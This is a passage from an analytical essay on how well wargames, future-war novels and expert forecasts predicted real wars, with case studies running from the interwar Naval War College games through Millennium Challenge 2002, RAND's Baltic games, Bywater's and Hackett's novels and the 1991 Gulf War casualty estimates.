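The players also poorly understood how the Japanese navy fought. Pyke (2016), in a thesis on American intelligence about Japan between the wars, found that the Americans judged Japan's industry and strategic position very accurately but made serious mistakes about its tactics and technology. The games' rules were based on such assessments, so they would have contained the same mistakes. Japan's oxygen-fuelled torpedo, for example, had a much longer range than any American one. On the night of 8–9 August 1942, off Savo Island in the Solomons, Japanese cruisers trained in night fighting sank four Allied heavy cruisers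 and lost no ship in the battle. Pyke argues that such errors mattered less than the correct judgments about industry, because the Americans planned a long war of attrition.

The games were most useful for testing the Navy's own plan. According to Norman Friedman, an evaluator's comments on the 1933 Big Game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific plan into the one the Navy carried out in 1943–45. The older plan had the fleet hurry to the Philippines, and the later one had it advance in stages and seize bases on the way. (Soon afterwards the college lost its place in the Chief of Naval Operations' office, and the Navy stopped asking for its views on new warships.)

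This makes Nimitz's remark weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The war resembled the games partly because people who had played them planned and fought it. Only Naval War College graduates could join the Navy's War Plans Division. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who had learned at the college what aircraft could do, commanded carriers at Midway. The games prepared these officers well, but that is different from predicting what Japan would do.

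### The SIGMA games of 1964

In the 1960s, the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of political and military games about Vietnam called SIGMA. One of them, SIGMA I-64, took place on 6–9 April 1964. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes a game of two moves, with three teams of about fifteen people each from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Umpires decided the results by judgment instead of looking them up in tables, a method called free adjudication. The game was designed to test American strategies in an escalating war, so the escalation was an assumption.

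In the 1964 games, American bombing did not make North Vietnam give up. The North Vietnamese team responded by sending more men south, so the American team had to choose between a larger war and a humiliating retreat. The United States began sustained bombing of the North on 2 March 1965 and continued, with pauses, until late 1968. By then it had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam, but the North still won in 1975. The Los Angeles Times headline *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) is therefore fair on the main point.

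The Hoover Institution makes a stronger claim, that the games accurately predicted when the bombing would begin and when Marines would land at Da Nang, which they did on 8 March 1965. But Washington chose both dates, and some of the players were rehearsing their own policy. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both took part in the games and were still advising the president when he made those choices. American officials playing North Vietnam also correctly judged how much punishment its leaders would accept, which is more impressive because they had no control over it.

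President Lyndon Johnson's government went ahead with the bombing anyway. One weakness of free adjudication is that supporters of bombing could easily dismiss the result by saying that the umpires had assumed bombing would fail. The game itself could not settle that disagreement. A player can show how Hanoi might respond to bombing, but intelligence analysts have to judge whether the real Hanoi could sustain that response.

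### Desert Crossing, 1999

After American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, General Anthony Zinni realised that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. Zinni led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. On 28–30 June 1999, according to the Hoover Institution, CENTCOM gathered over 70 people from the State and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and elsewhere to discuss a draft plan called Desert Crossing. The meeting was more a structured discussion than a contest.

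The participants considered a "worst case" and a "most likely" case for Iraq after Saddam. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises their report, which the National Security Archive, an independent research institute, obtained and published. The participants expected rivals to compete for power, and thought Iraqi society might split along religious and ethnic lines and some factions might try to eliminate their enemies in "widespread bloodshed". They also thought that restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or subservient to foreigners. Most of this happened after the American-led invasion of March 2003.

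Other judgments were less accurate. The participants agreed that the United States would not intervene without a coalition except in the most dire circumstances, such as the use of weapons of mass destruction or a humanitarian catastrophe. In 2003 neither had occurred. The United States had Britain and some other allies, so the forecast was not entirely wrong, but its readers would not have expected an invasion over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. *Desert Crossing* (2007), on the blog A Horse of Peas, notes that most of the scenario concerned events inside Iraq that might draw the Americans in. The participants also thought a democratic government was unfeasible. Iraq has held competitive elections since 2005, though few people would call the result a stable democracy.

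The most quoted number from Desert Crossing, 400,000 troops, was an assumption. In CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, the National Security Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said the game suggested that Iraq would have become a failed state even with that many. This overstates what a three-day discussion can establish. The participants named problems that might persist with 400,000 troops, but they had no way to measure how much worse they would be with the 160,000 or so that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved. RAND's *After Saddam*, a study of the occupation's planning, uses a rule of thumb from Bosnia and Kosovo of 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which gives 500,000 soldiers for 25 million Iraqis.

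Zinni, who had retired in 2000, called CENTCOM before the invasion to recommend Desert Crossing and was told that nobody had heard of it. But General Victor Renuart remembered that CENTCOM's planners had considered its conclusions and rejected them, because they called for three armoured divisions and the planners wanted one, with a light infantry division. The two accounts could both be true, since the headquarters was large and had high staff turnover, and some people there may have known of Desert Crossing when others did not.

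The planners of 2003 got the same warning from their own staff. In January and February of that year, staff at the headquarters of the invading land forces ran wargames with a "red team" to challenge the plan. Some of them concluded that the campaign would destroy every means of controlling Iraq and leave American units in the wrong places to restore order. They told their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, but he kept the invasion plan because he thought the Iraqi army was the greatest immediate threat and he did not have enough troops both to fight it and to secure the country. He approved work on a follow-up plan, but the final draft appeared on 12 April, when looting had already begun in Baghdad.

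RAND adds that these planners calculated how many troops they needed on the assumption that Iraq would still have an effective local police force, but the police largely disappeared during the fighting. The planners had also discussed a possible insurgency but didn't believe it would affect their choice of plan.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was a $250 million exercise that the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002 with real troops and computer simulations. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which American forces use superior information to win quickly, much as *Joint Vision 2020* had promised. The imagined war took place in the Persian Gulf in 2007. American officers commanded the Blue side, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing Red side. He played a rebellious general who controlled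 the south of a hostile country.

Van Riper's (2002) classified report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains why he attacked first. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf and sent what amounted to an ultimatum, with a deadline of 27 July. Red tried twice to open talks and failed. Van Riper knew that the United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, concluded that it was about to attack, and fired missiles from land, sea and air before it could. To keep his plans from American eavesdroppers, he sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. Blue's own analysts had noticed Red training for a simultaneous strike on a valuable American ship, but Blue was not ready for one.

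A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted major warships and four amphibious ships among Blue's losses. The controllers overruled the officer and declared only four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers started with the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on and set its losses to match.

There are several accounts of why they did this. Officials argued that stopping a very expensive exercise in its first days would have been wasteful, and that Blue could learn more by continuing. The command also had live events on a fixed timetable, including a parachute drop. On 29 July a controller told Red's staff that the controllers were setting conditions for Blue to proceed because it was up against "a real world event".

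Unfairness in the simulation explains some of Blue's losses, because a fault in the linked computer models had stopped Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when the naval officer removed all the hits from those missiles, Blue's losses fell by just one ship, a cruiser.

Van Riper believed the controllers had arranged for the concept to succeed. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and sent orders directly to Red's staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. The director refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, first because this did not suit the character he was playing and later because the reply would have required a higher level of secrecy. When Blue could not gather enough strength to take four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to surrender two. Van Riper considered the result "preordained"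 from 31 July at the latest. The command conceded in its final report that controllers had constrained Red until the outcome was scripted.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Restoring the fleet was reasonable because it let thousands of people continue training, and many of the restrictions on Red had practical causes, such as too few staff for a night shift. Van Riper was also angry and could not see everything Blue was doing. But even if the script had practical reasons, Blue's victory was not evidence for the concept if Blue was going to win whether the concept was good or bad. Van Riper thought the only honest way to present the exercise was as training.

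Letting the opponent choose freely makes a wargame a test, because the opponent can then produce a result the sponsor does not want. A free opponent can also correct the assumption that the enemy will act as one's own side would. The controllers' intelligence staff had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped the assumption only after detailed briefings on Red's couriers and prearranged orders.

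Van Riper's report was secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released most of it, eleven years after Nate Jones requested it. In the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024), Jones, by then at The Washington Post, says the findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later conflicts. In Iraq, the resemblance appeared only after the invasion, which itself went roughly as the concept promised. Van Riper had given Red several terrorist groups with separate aims, so that defeating the army would not stop them, and the Americans in Iraq soon faced loose coalitions of former officials, Islamists and foreign fighters.

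### RAND's Baltic games

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, RAND ran a series of wargames about a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. The players were RAND analysts and military and civilian staff from the US armed services and several headquarters. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometres wide, and tables based partly on computer models determined the outcome of the fighting. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, Shlapak and Johnson reported the "unambiguous" finding that NATO could not defend the Baltic states with the forces it had.

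The designers had assumed several things before anybody moved:

- Russia attacks, in order to show that NATO can't protect its members and to divide the alliance.
- NATO has about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry and aircraft but no tanks.
- Each Russian brigade in the region can send one battalion group, and Russia keeps as many troops facing Ukraine as in summer 2014.
- Poland's army stays at home to defend Poland.
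- The Russian air force is "moderately competent".
- Nobody uses nuclear weapons.

The Russian players reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours. Shlapak and Johnson counted 22 Russian battalions against 12 for NATO, but it mattered more that the Russians had tanks and much more artillery. NATO's infantry could not retreat fast enough, and the Russians destroyed it or drove round it. NATO aircraft did a lot of damage but did not have time to stop the advance. In further games with about seven brigades in place, three of them heavily armoured, NATO avoided a quick defeat. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that three additional armoured brigades would cost about $2.7 billion a year to run.

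The games shared a map, much the same forces and the same basic rules, so an error in the rules would have affected all of them, and the range of 36 to 60 hours is not a margin of error. The highway from the Russian border to Tallinn is about 200 kilometres long, so the Russians had to average between 3.3 and 5.6 kilometres an hour, day and night, and bring their fuel and ammunition with them. After Russia's army had performed far worse in Ukraine than in the games, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* whether it could have supplied such an advance. They also pointed out that Russia had a much greater advantage in numbers in the Baltic games than in Ukraine, and that the designers had assumed it would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. A speaker at the Swedish Defence University criticised this kind of combat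 table for overestimating Russian performance and treating NATO as a single force.

The conclusion that a few light battalions could not stop a large armoured force is therefore more reliable than the estimated number of hours. Neither is evidence of whether Russia would attack. Hans Kristensen complained in *RAND Report Questions Nuclear Role In Defending Baltic States* (2016) that Shlapak and Johnson spent little time on why it would. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) listed three common objections: that Russia had no reason to attack a NATO member, that a stronger defence might provoke the war it was meant to prevent, and that small incursions were a more difficult threat than a full invasion.

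The objection about small incursions concerns the choice of scenario, and other designers have since chosen different ones. The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could ‘achieve goals’* describes a game in which the Russian side occupies the Lithuanian town of Marijampole and calls the occupation a humanitarian mission. The American side declines to invoke Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence, and a German brigade already in Lithuania does not intervene. In RAND's games NATO always fought. Whether NATO would fight is probably the most important question about such a war, and different people answered it in the two cases using different assumptions.

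No war has tested either result. In 2017 NATO sent four multinational battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, far fewer troops than RAND had recommended. Cindy Regnier, who studied the influence of RAND's games, argues that they helped make the deployment possible. If Russia never attacks, nobody will be able to tell from the games whether the deployment deterred it.

### Possible moves and likely ones

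Across these cases, the players were good at finding things an adversary could do, such as absorbing bombing, striking first or sending orders by courier. The games provided almost no evidence about whether or when a war would happen.

The main reason is that a single play is enough to reveal a possible move. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop crisis games, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent trying to win can think of some of them. Once Van Riper had attacked first, Blue's officers knew, without repeating the game, that their build-up could provoke such an attack.

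To estimate a likelihood, they would have needed many games and players who chose as the real adversary would. If one Red player in twenty would try a certain surprise attack, the chance that at least one player tries it in sixty games with different players is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. An admiral could truthfully say that the attack had come up in the games, although 19 players in 20 had ignored it. Nimitz's remark about "so many different ways" describes the range of moves that came up, not how likely each one was. Even the figure of one in twenty would describe American officers playing Japan rather than the Japanese naval staff.

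Dates are even less reliable as forecasts, because the designers choose them. Millennium Challenge was set in 2007 because Joint Forces Command wanted to test a concept for that year. RAND's players began with Russian troops about to cross the border. A game that starts from a fixed crisis assumes the crisis will happen, so it can't show how likely it is. A Horse of Peas says of Desert Crossing that games "don't predict very well" and that its value lay in getting the right people to examine the right questions. That is a sensible standard, and Desert Crossing does better by it than as a forecast.

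As with novels about future wars, people mostly remember the games that seem to have come true. Journalists wrote about SIGMA in 1985 and Desert Crossing in 2006, when it was already known how the wars had gone. Students at the Naval War College also played wargames against the British navy after the First World War, but people rarely mention those games because no such war followed. People are also selective about what they remember from a single game. Headlines about Desert Crossing mention the bloodshed in its report but not its judgment about when America would intervene.

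The Japanese navy's experience suggests that wargaming does not ensure victory. Its leaders credited wargames with helping them beat Russia in 1904–05, and its staff college made the games a regular part of the curriculum. But according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese games became deterministic between the world wars, and officers began to use their results as evidence. At Newport, by contrast, instructors encouraged students to question the rules.

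## Novels and stories of future war

A novelist decides what both sides do, when the war starts and how it ends, so no opponent can upset the plan as Van Riper did in Millennium Challenge. That makes fiction a poor way to test a plan, but officers have written a lot of it, and it reaches people who never see a staff paper. General Sir John Hackett's novel *The Third World War* (1978) sold about three million copies, according to Michaels's *General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War* (2016), and the British prime minister gave a copy to President Jimmy Carter.

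### Four hundred stories, and a rule for choosing six

I. F. Clarke, a historian of the genre, estimated in *Future-War Fiction* (1997) that at least 400 stories of future war appeared in English, French or German between 1871 and 1914. Most sold briefly and then ended up with rare-book dealers. If one in a hundred resembled the First World War, there would be at least four to rediscover, even if none of the writers had any foresight.

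*The Great War of 189-*, which Rear-Admiral Philip Colomb wrote with several war correspondents in the early 1890s, can seem prophetic if only its opening is quoted. The war begins with an attempt to assassinate a prince in the Balkans, and alliances then pull in Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany and France, as happened in 1914. But in the rest of the book, Britain fights on Germany's side, most battles take a day, and the war is over by Christmas.

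For a fair comparison, works were chosen without regard to how accurate they proved. Each had to be written by a military officer or specialist, or taken up by armed forces, and had to describe a war set in what was then the near future and is now the past or present. Six well-known works meet these criteria. The selection still favors accurate works somewhat, because a lucky prediction can make a book influential. Hector Bywater, for example, would be much less famous if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor.

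| Work | Date of the war | Technology | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Chesney, *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) | Near future. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 | Mostly weapons of the day | Germany invades Britain, which it never did |
| Hector Bywater, *The Great Pacific War* (1925) | 1931–33. The war came in 1941–45 | Good on ships and landings, poor on aircraft carriers | Right about Japan's first moves, wrong about its quick surrender |
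| John Hackett, *The Third World War* (1978) | August 1985. No such war came | Mostly weapons in service or development | The Soviet Union attacks NATO and collapses. It collapsed without attacking |
| Ralph Peters, *The War in 2020* (1991) | 2020. No such war came | Good on drones and computer viruses | Japan is the main enemy and the Soviet Union survives, both wrong |
| P. W. Singer and August Cole, *Ghost Fleet* (2015) | No year given. No such war by late 2026 | Good on drones and hacking, wrong so far on the ship-mounted electromagnetic gun | China seizes Hawaii |
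| Richard Shirreff, *2017: War with Russia* (2016) | 2017. No such war by late 2026 | Weapons of the day | Russia seizes a land corridor to Crimea, as it did in 2022, and invades the Baltic states, which it has not done |

Bywater, Hackett, Peters and Shirreff all gave dates for their wars, and none of those wars started on time. It would still be wrong to judge the books on dates alone, because a reader who dismissed all four wars would have been unprepared for the Pacific war that began in 1941.

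### The enemy of the day

Linney (2015), in *Victorian and Edwardian Invasion Literature and Russia*, counted Britain's enemies in 135 stories published between 1871 and 1914. From 1886 to 1905, France was an enemy in 31 of them, Russia in 29 and Germany in 14. From 1906 to 1914, Germany was an enemy in 41, while France and Russia were enemies in one each.

The writers' choice of enemy followed diplomacy. Britain settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and each country then almost disappeared as an enemy in fiction. Stories about Germany had begun to increase in 1899, the year after it passed a law to build a large navy. By 1914 nearly every author had the right enemy, but by then any newspaper reader could have named it. An author of the 1890s who looked twenty years ahead would probably have put Britain on the wrong side. William Le Queux, the most commercially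 successful of these writers, published a novel in 1894 in which France and Russia invade Britain, and another in 1906 in which Germany does.

The choice of stories also affects how far-sighted the genre looks. Cecil Eby, an earlier scholar, found Germany in 41 of 60 works, or 68 per cent. Germany appears in 51 per cent of the works in Linney's longer list, which includes short stories.

Peters made the same kind of mistake in 1991. In his novel, Japan arms a coalition of Muslim countries against a crumbling Soviet Union, which American troops try to save. China has withdrawn into isolation. The novel was published on 1 March 1991, according to Kirkus Reviews, less than ten months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Wallace (2020), in *Reading 'The War in 2020' in 2020*, thinks Peters was extrapolating from Japan's boom in the 1980s, much as RAND's economists had two years earlier. Wallace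 credits Peters with predicting a deadly pandemic and a series of seemingly endless American wars in poor countries.

Peters did much better on technology. Kott and Perconti took twelve of their 81 statements from the novel and called the accuracy of some of its technologies "uncanny". They thought this might reflect his work in Army intelligence. That job let him see weapons in development, but it evidently did not help him predict which countries would be rivals thirty years later.

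*The Next War* (1996), by former US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger and Peter Schweizer, described American wars with Mexico, Iran, Russia, Japan and China between 1998 and 2008. The book was meant to show that America was spending too little on defense, according to Clarke (1997), in *Before and After The Battle of Dorking*. None of the wars it described happened, and in those years the United States instead fought Serbia, the Taliban and Iraq.

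### Bywater's Pacific war

Bywater, a British naval journalist, was the most accurate of the six. Isegoria's *The Great Pacific War* (2026) quotes a naval tactics textbook that credits him with most of the lessons that war-game players at the US Naval War College took twenty years to work out.

In his novel, military leaders take control of Japan's government and try to dominate China, which leads to a quarrel with the United States. Japan attacks without declaring war. It blocks the Panama Canal, destroys the American squadron in the Philippines, captures Guam and lands troops at Lingayen Gulf and Lamon Bay on Luzon, the main Philippine island. After a reckless dash towards Japan fails, the Americans advance across the central Pacific one island group at a time. Much of this happened from 1941 onwards, including both landings on Luzon.

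Much of Bywater's success probably came from working with real distances, fuel ranges and ships, and with the two navies' known building plans. The geography was the same in 1941 as in 1925, including the width of the Pacific and the direct route from the beaches at Lingayen to the plain north of Manila.

Bywater was less accurate about things that could change. Wetherall (2006), in *The Great Pacific War*, notes that Pearl Harbor came ten years late by Bywater's timetable. Japan's army did seize Manchuria in 1931, so he was closer on when the aggression would start than on when it would reach the Americans. His decisive battle is a gunfight between battleships. At the end, American aircraft drop leaflets on Tokyo asking the Japanese to stop wasting lives, and Japan makes peace. In the actual war, Japan fought on through the firebombing of its cities and surrendered only after two atomic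 bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

In an article on HistoryNet about Bywater, William Honan finds many smaller matches. For example, Bywater's attacking fleet includes the battleships *Hiei* and *Kirishima*, which both sailed with the force that attacked Pearl Harbor. But Japan had only four fast capital ships of that class, so picking two at random would give the right pair one time in six. A novel with hundreds of such details will contain some striking matches by luck.

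Honan also argues that Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, took his strategy from the novel. Yamamoto was naval attaché in Washington soon after it came out, and Japanese officials there reported home about it. His own reports no longer exist. The main evidence for his views is a former officer's memory of a 1928 lecture in which Yamamoto proposed attacking Hawaii with naval aircraft. In Bywater's novel, the Japanese do not attack Hawaii, and guns decide the battles. Kirkus Reviews calls Honan's evidence circumstantial, which seems fair, since Bywater and Yamamoto could each have chosen Lingayen Gulf by looking at a map.

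Honan also credits Bywater with influencing the US Navy, because it dropped its plan for a reckless dash a year and a half after he published the island-hopping idea. Norman Friedman, however, traces the plan the Navy carried out to a 1933 wargame. If Honan is right about either navy, Bywater's readers helped make his story come true, as the Naval War College's players did with their games. The novel still failed in its purpose, which was to persuade Japan that such a war would ruin it.

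Other writers had described a Japanese attack before Bywater. Homer Lea's 1909 book described Japan conquering California, Oregon, Washington and Alaska, and about twenty writers imitated it. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor, 1899* describes a magazine story in which Japan seizes Pearl Harbor with the help of a specially armed cruiser. A newspaper editor remembered the story only after reading one of Honan's articles about Bywater.

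### Devices and their uses

H. G. Wells was not a soldier, so his stories fall outside the rule, but they are the best-known cases of weapons foreseen in fiction. In "The Land Ironclads" (1903), huge armoured machines cross trenches that infantry cannot take. Wells understood the purpose of such a machine but greatly overestimated what it could achieve at first. In his story, about a dozen of them beat an army in a morning. When Britain first used tanks, in September 1916, many broke down or got stuck, and armies needed nearly two more years to learn how to combine them with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

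Wells was further off about the use of the atomic bomb, a term he invented. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the bombs destroy cities in a war in 1956. The first real ones fell in 1945, so progress was faster than he described, with a pace ratio of about 1.4. (The physicist Leo Szilard had read the novel before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, so Wells may have contributed a little to the bomb's development.) Wells thought the destruction would shock nations into giving up war and forming a world government. Instead, governments built tens of thousands of bombs and kept them to deter one another.

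In the 1880s the French artist Albert Robida drew armoured vehicles, poison gas, flame-throwers and germ weapons as comedy, so novelists could have written about the weapons of the First World War long before it began. Yet Clarke finds that the many writers who described a war between Britain and Germany before 1914 entirely failed to foresee the kind of warfare that began in the autumn of 1914. They mostly expected quick battles and few casualties. Many military professionals agreed, including an instructor at West Point who wrote in 1901 that wars between civilised nations would be short.

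Ivan Bloch, who used statistics instead of fiction, came closer. He spent about nine years studying troop numbers, rates of fire and casualties in recent wars, and concluded in the late 1890s that a great war would destroy the existing political order. He was largely right, but he also thought this danger made such a war impossible.

In "Danger!", a story published just before war broke out in 1914, Arthur Conan Doyle foresaw that submarines would be used against merchant ships. A small country in the story defeats Britain by sinking the ships that bring its food. Navies already had submarines, so Doyle was forecasting what a desperate government would do with them. Several naval officers told the magazine that printed the story that no civilised nation would behave like that, but a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915.

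In *Ghost Fleet*, the Chinese attack American satellites and exploit flaws hidden in American microchips, and the US Navy fights back with an electromagnetic gun on the destroyer *Zumwalt*. The real Navy stopped developing its electromagnetic gun in 2021 and has been fitting the *Zumwalt* with hypersonic missiles. But Russia did open its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by hacking a satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces used. As with the technology lists, the novel's forecasts about information systems were more accurate than its forecast about the gun.

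### How purpose shapes the plot

Chesney, an army engineer, told the publisher John Blackwood in February 1871, before he began writing, that a tale of a successful invasion would be a useful way to show that Britain's army needed "a thorough reorganisation". This purpose decided most of the plot. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, so Chesney had to send the fleet far away. He made Germany the invader, although Britain was on good terms with it, because, according to Clarke, no other power could conceivably have tried an invasion after France's defeat in 1870. Britain had to lose because a victory would have suggested that the army was good enough.

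The story sold more than 80,000 copies as a pamphlet by mid-July. The prime minister, William Gladstone, spoke out against its "alarmism", and about twenty authors published replies. The panic was over by the following April. Clarke takes Chesney's remedy to be conscription, which Britain did not introduce until 1916. Admirers later exaggerated the story's effect. In 1915 the American publisher George Haven Putnam wrote that it had brought Britain's Volunteer Force into existence, but the force dated from 1859, and Chesney's narrator belongs to it.

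Some writers wanted to attract recruits and raise morale. Émile Driant, a French officer who wrote as Capitaine Danrit, published about twelve future-war stories and dedicated one to his old regiment, which he hoped to accompany in a "holy war" against Germany. He also wrote about wars against Britain and against invaders from Africa and Asia. He was right about war with Germany, and died in it at Verdun in 1916, but he had named so many enemies that this is weak evidence of foresight.

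Newspapers published stories of future war to attract readers. Alfred Harmsworth commissioned Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* for the *Daily Mail*, and the book edition sold over a million copies. According to a well-known account, Harmsworth changed the route of the German advance so that it passed through towns where the paper could gain customers.

Hackett's drafts are the clearest case, because his papers survive. In the first version, Soviet-led forces reach the French border in as little as four days, and NATO invades the continent two years later and wins. Retired American and West German generals told him this would damage public confidence in NATO. Adam Seipp, writing for the US Army War College's War Room, quotes Hackett's reply that "the object of a cautionary tale is to make children behave better", not to terrify them. In the published version, NATO has rearmed in time and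 holds. This change had nothing to do with the military balance of the 1980s. Seipp also found that the American army in the novel came almost directly from General William DePuy, who had been in charge of reforming the real army and described it as he hoped it would become.

In the story, the Soviet Union destroys Birmingham with a one-megaton warhead. Even the city may have been chosen for convenience. Michaels thinks the details most likely came from a secret 1961 British study of exactly such an attack.

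The Soviet Union collapses at the end of every draft. Hackett deserves some credit for this, since eleven years later none of RAND's five Soviet cases allowed for a collapse. In Reason's *The Empire Disintegrates*, a review of Hackett's 1982 sequel, the military historian Jeffrey Record called a quick wartime collapse "self-delusion". Record underestimated how fragile the Soviet Union was, but his objection to Hackett's reason for the war has held up better. Hackett's Soviet leaders attack because they fear they are losing power. In 1989 the real leaders were losing power in Eastern Europe, but they kept their troops in barracks.

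Michaels finds the same motive in Shirreff's account of Vladimir Putin's decision to attack the Baltic states, and complains that far more thought goes into the battlefield in such books than into why anyone would start the war. This does little harm to a thriller, but it is a serious fault if the book is used as a forecast.

An author's purpose probably also affects when the war is set. Shirreff, who had been NATO's deputy supreme commander in Europe, set his war one year ahead. Hackett set his seven years ahead, which allowed time for the rearmament he wanted. An author who thought war most likely in thirty years would have little reason to write a novel to influence this year's defence budget, so authors who want to warn people tend to choose early dates, whatever they privately believe.

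### The case for "useful fiction"

Singer and Cole use the term "useful fiction" for stories that combine a plot with research on real trends and technologies. *Ghost Fleet* has hundreds of endnotes, and American armed forces have put it on their reading lists. Governments now commission such work. The French defence ministry hired a team of science-fiction writers in 2020, and a British defence laboratory published a collection by Singer and Cole in 2023.

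Supporters argue that busy officers will finish and remember a story but only skim a report. A writer also must decide what a sailor does when the screens go blank, and so may notice problems they would miss when listing technologies. Wavell Room (2020), a British military website, complains that people too easily dismiss this approach as frivolous. It gives the example of Max Brooks, who cites Hackett as an influence on his zombie novel *World War Z*. Brooks became a fellow of the Modern War Institute at West Point and co-edited two books that teach military science through science fiction.

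The claim about memory is believable. An instructor of American air force cadets wrote to Hackett that the cadets kept objecting, "But, Sir, Hackett said this", in discussions of the Warsaw Pact. But the cadets were treating a plot as evidence. Prabowo Subianto, later Indonesia's president, did the same in 2018 when he warned that his country might cease to exist by 2030 and cited *Ghost Fleet*, in which Indonesia has fallen apart. Vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is, so a memorable story could make its readers' forecasts worse.

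Sales, reading lists and anecdotes like these show influence rather than foresight. To measure foresight, a staff college could give one group of officers a story and another group a plain report with the same facts. Both groups would estimate the probability that certain events would happen by set dates, including some events that appear in neither text, and the college would compare their Brier scores. It could also ask each group to list what an adversary might do, since stories, like wargames, may be more useful for finding possible moves than for judging which are likely.

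Commissioned stories are also subject to pressure from whoever pays for them. Hackett rewrote his fictional war after officers objected to the first version, even though they were not paying him. A defence ministry that pays for a story has more power than those officers had to remove an ending it dislikes.

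## What experts predicted on the eve of war

Experts forecasting a war that may start within weeks should have an easier task than novelists who set one years ahead, because the armies are already near the border and their weapons exist. The main unknowns are what the leaders will decide and how well the troops will fight. Before an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, most experts who published forecasts expected the coalition to have a much harder war than it did. Many of those who published forecasts before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the opposite error and expected the war to be much easier for Russia than it was.

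### American casualties in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A month later, *U.S. News & World Report* reported that American military planners expected 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded in a war to drive Iraq out. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), these numbers shocked the public and became the benchmark for later debate. The planners probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps and a force of Marines.

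President George H. W. Bush then approved a plan with two army corps and a move around the Iraqi flank, but official casualty estimates stayed high. In December, Central Command's medical staff reportedly expected 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In mid-February the Army's personnel command still forecast 20,000 in the first five days of combat.

Independent analysts made their own estimates. Barry Posen, a political scientist, used casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and from Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973, and expected about 20 days of ground fighting. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a computer model in which each side adjusts its pace as its losses mount. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel, used a model based on data from past battles. The political scientist John Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without a model. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And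 Losses* (1991) printed several of these estimates just after the war, including one from the Center for Defense Information, a group critical of the Pentagon.

| Forecaster | Americans killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Defense Information (drive to Baghdad) | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Central Command medical staff | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Epstein | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 |
| Dupuy | at least 1,300 | up to 15,000 |
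| Posen | 1,000 in the milder case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Mearsheimer | under 1,000 | no figure |
| **Actual** | **148** | **615** |

The actual figures are the official count of Americans killed and wounded in action. Other counts are lower (one gives 102 killed), but the difference is small next to forecasts in the thousands. The coalition bombed for 38 days and then won the ground war in about 100 hours.

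Newspapers praised Mearsheimer as the one expert who had been right. He deserved some of the praise, but his forecast of "fewer than 1,000" dead would also have been right if 900 had died, and Posen's milder case was 1,000. Mearsheimer was also partly wrong about how the coalition would win. Like everyone else, he didn't foresee the long air campaign, and he expected breakthroughs in the heart of the Iraqi defences to keep losses low.

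Dupuy told reporters that everything was turning out exactly as he had said. The Dupuy Institute still lists 1991 among three operations whose casualties it says it predicted correctly. However, its own review, *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), found that actual losses were below his lowest estimate, even with a 50 per cent margin of error. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, credits Dupuy with a forecast of 3,337 casualties and argues that Army planners would have done better with his method. That forecast was about five times too high, while the Army's forecast of 20,000 was more than thirty times too high. Dupuy's estimate for the length of the whole war was very close to the actual 42 days, though he expected less of it to be bombing.

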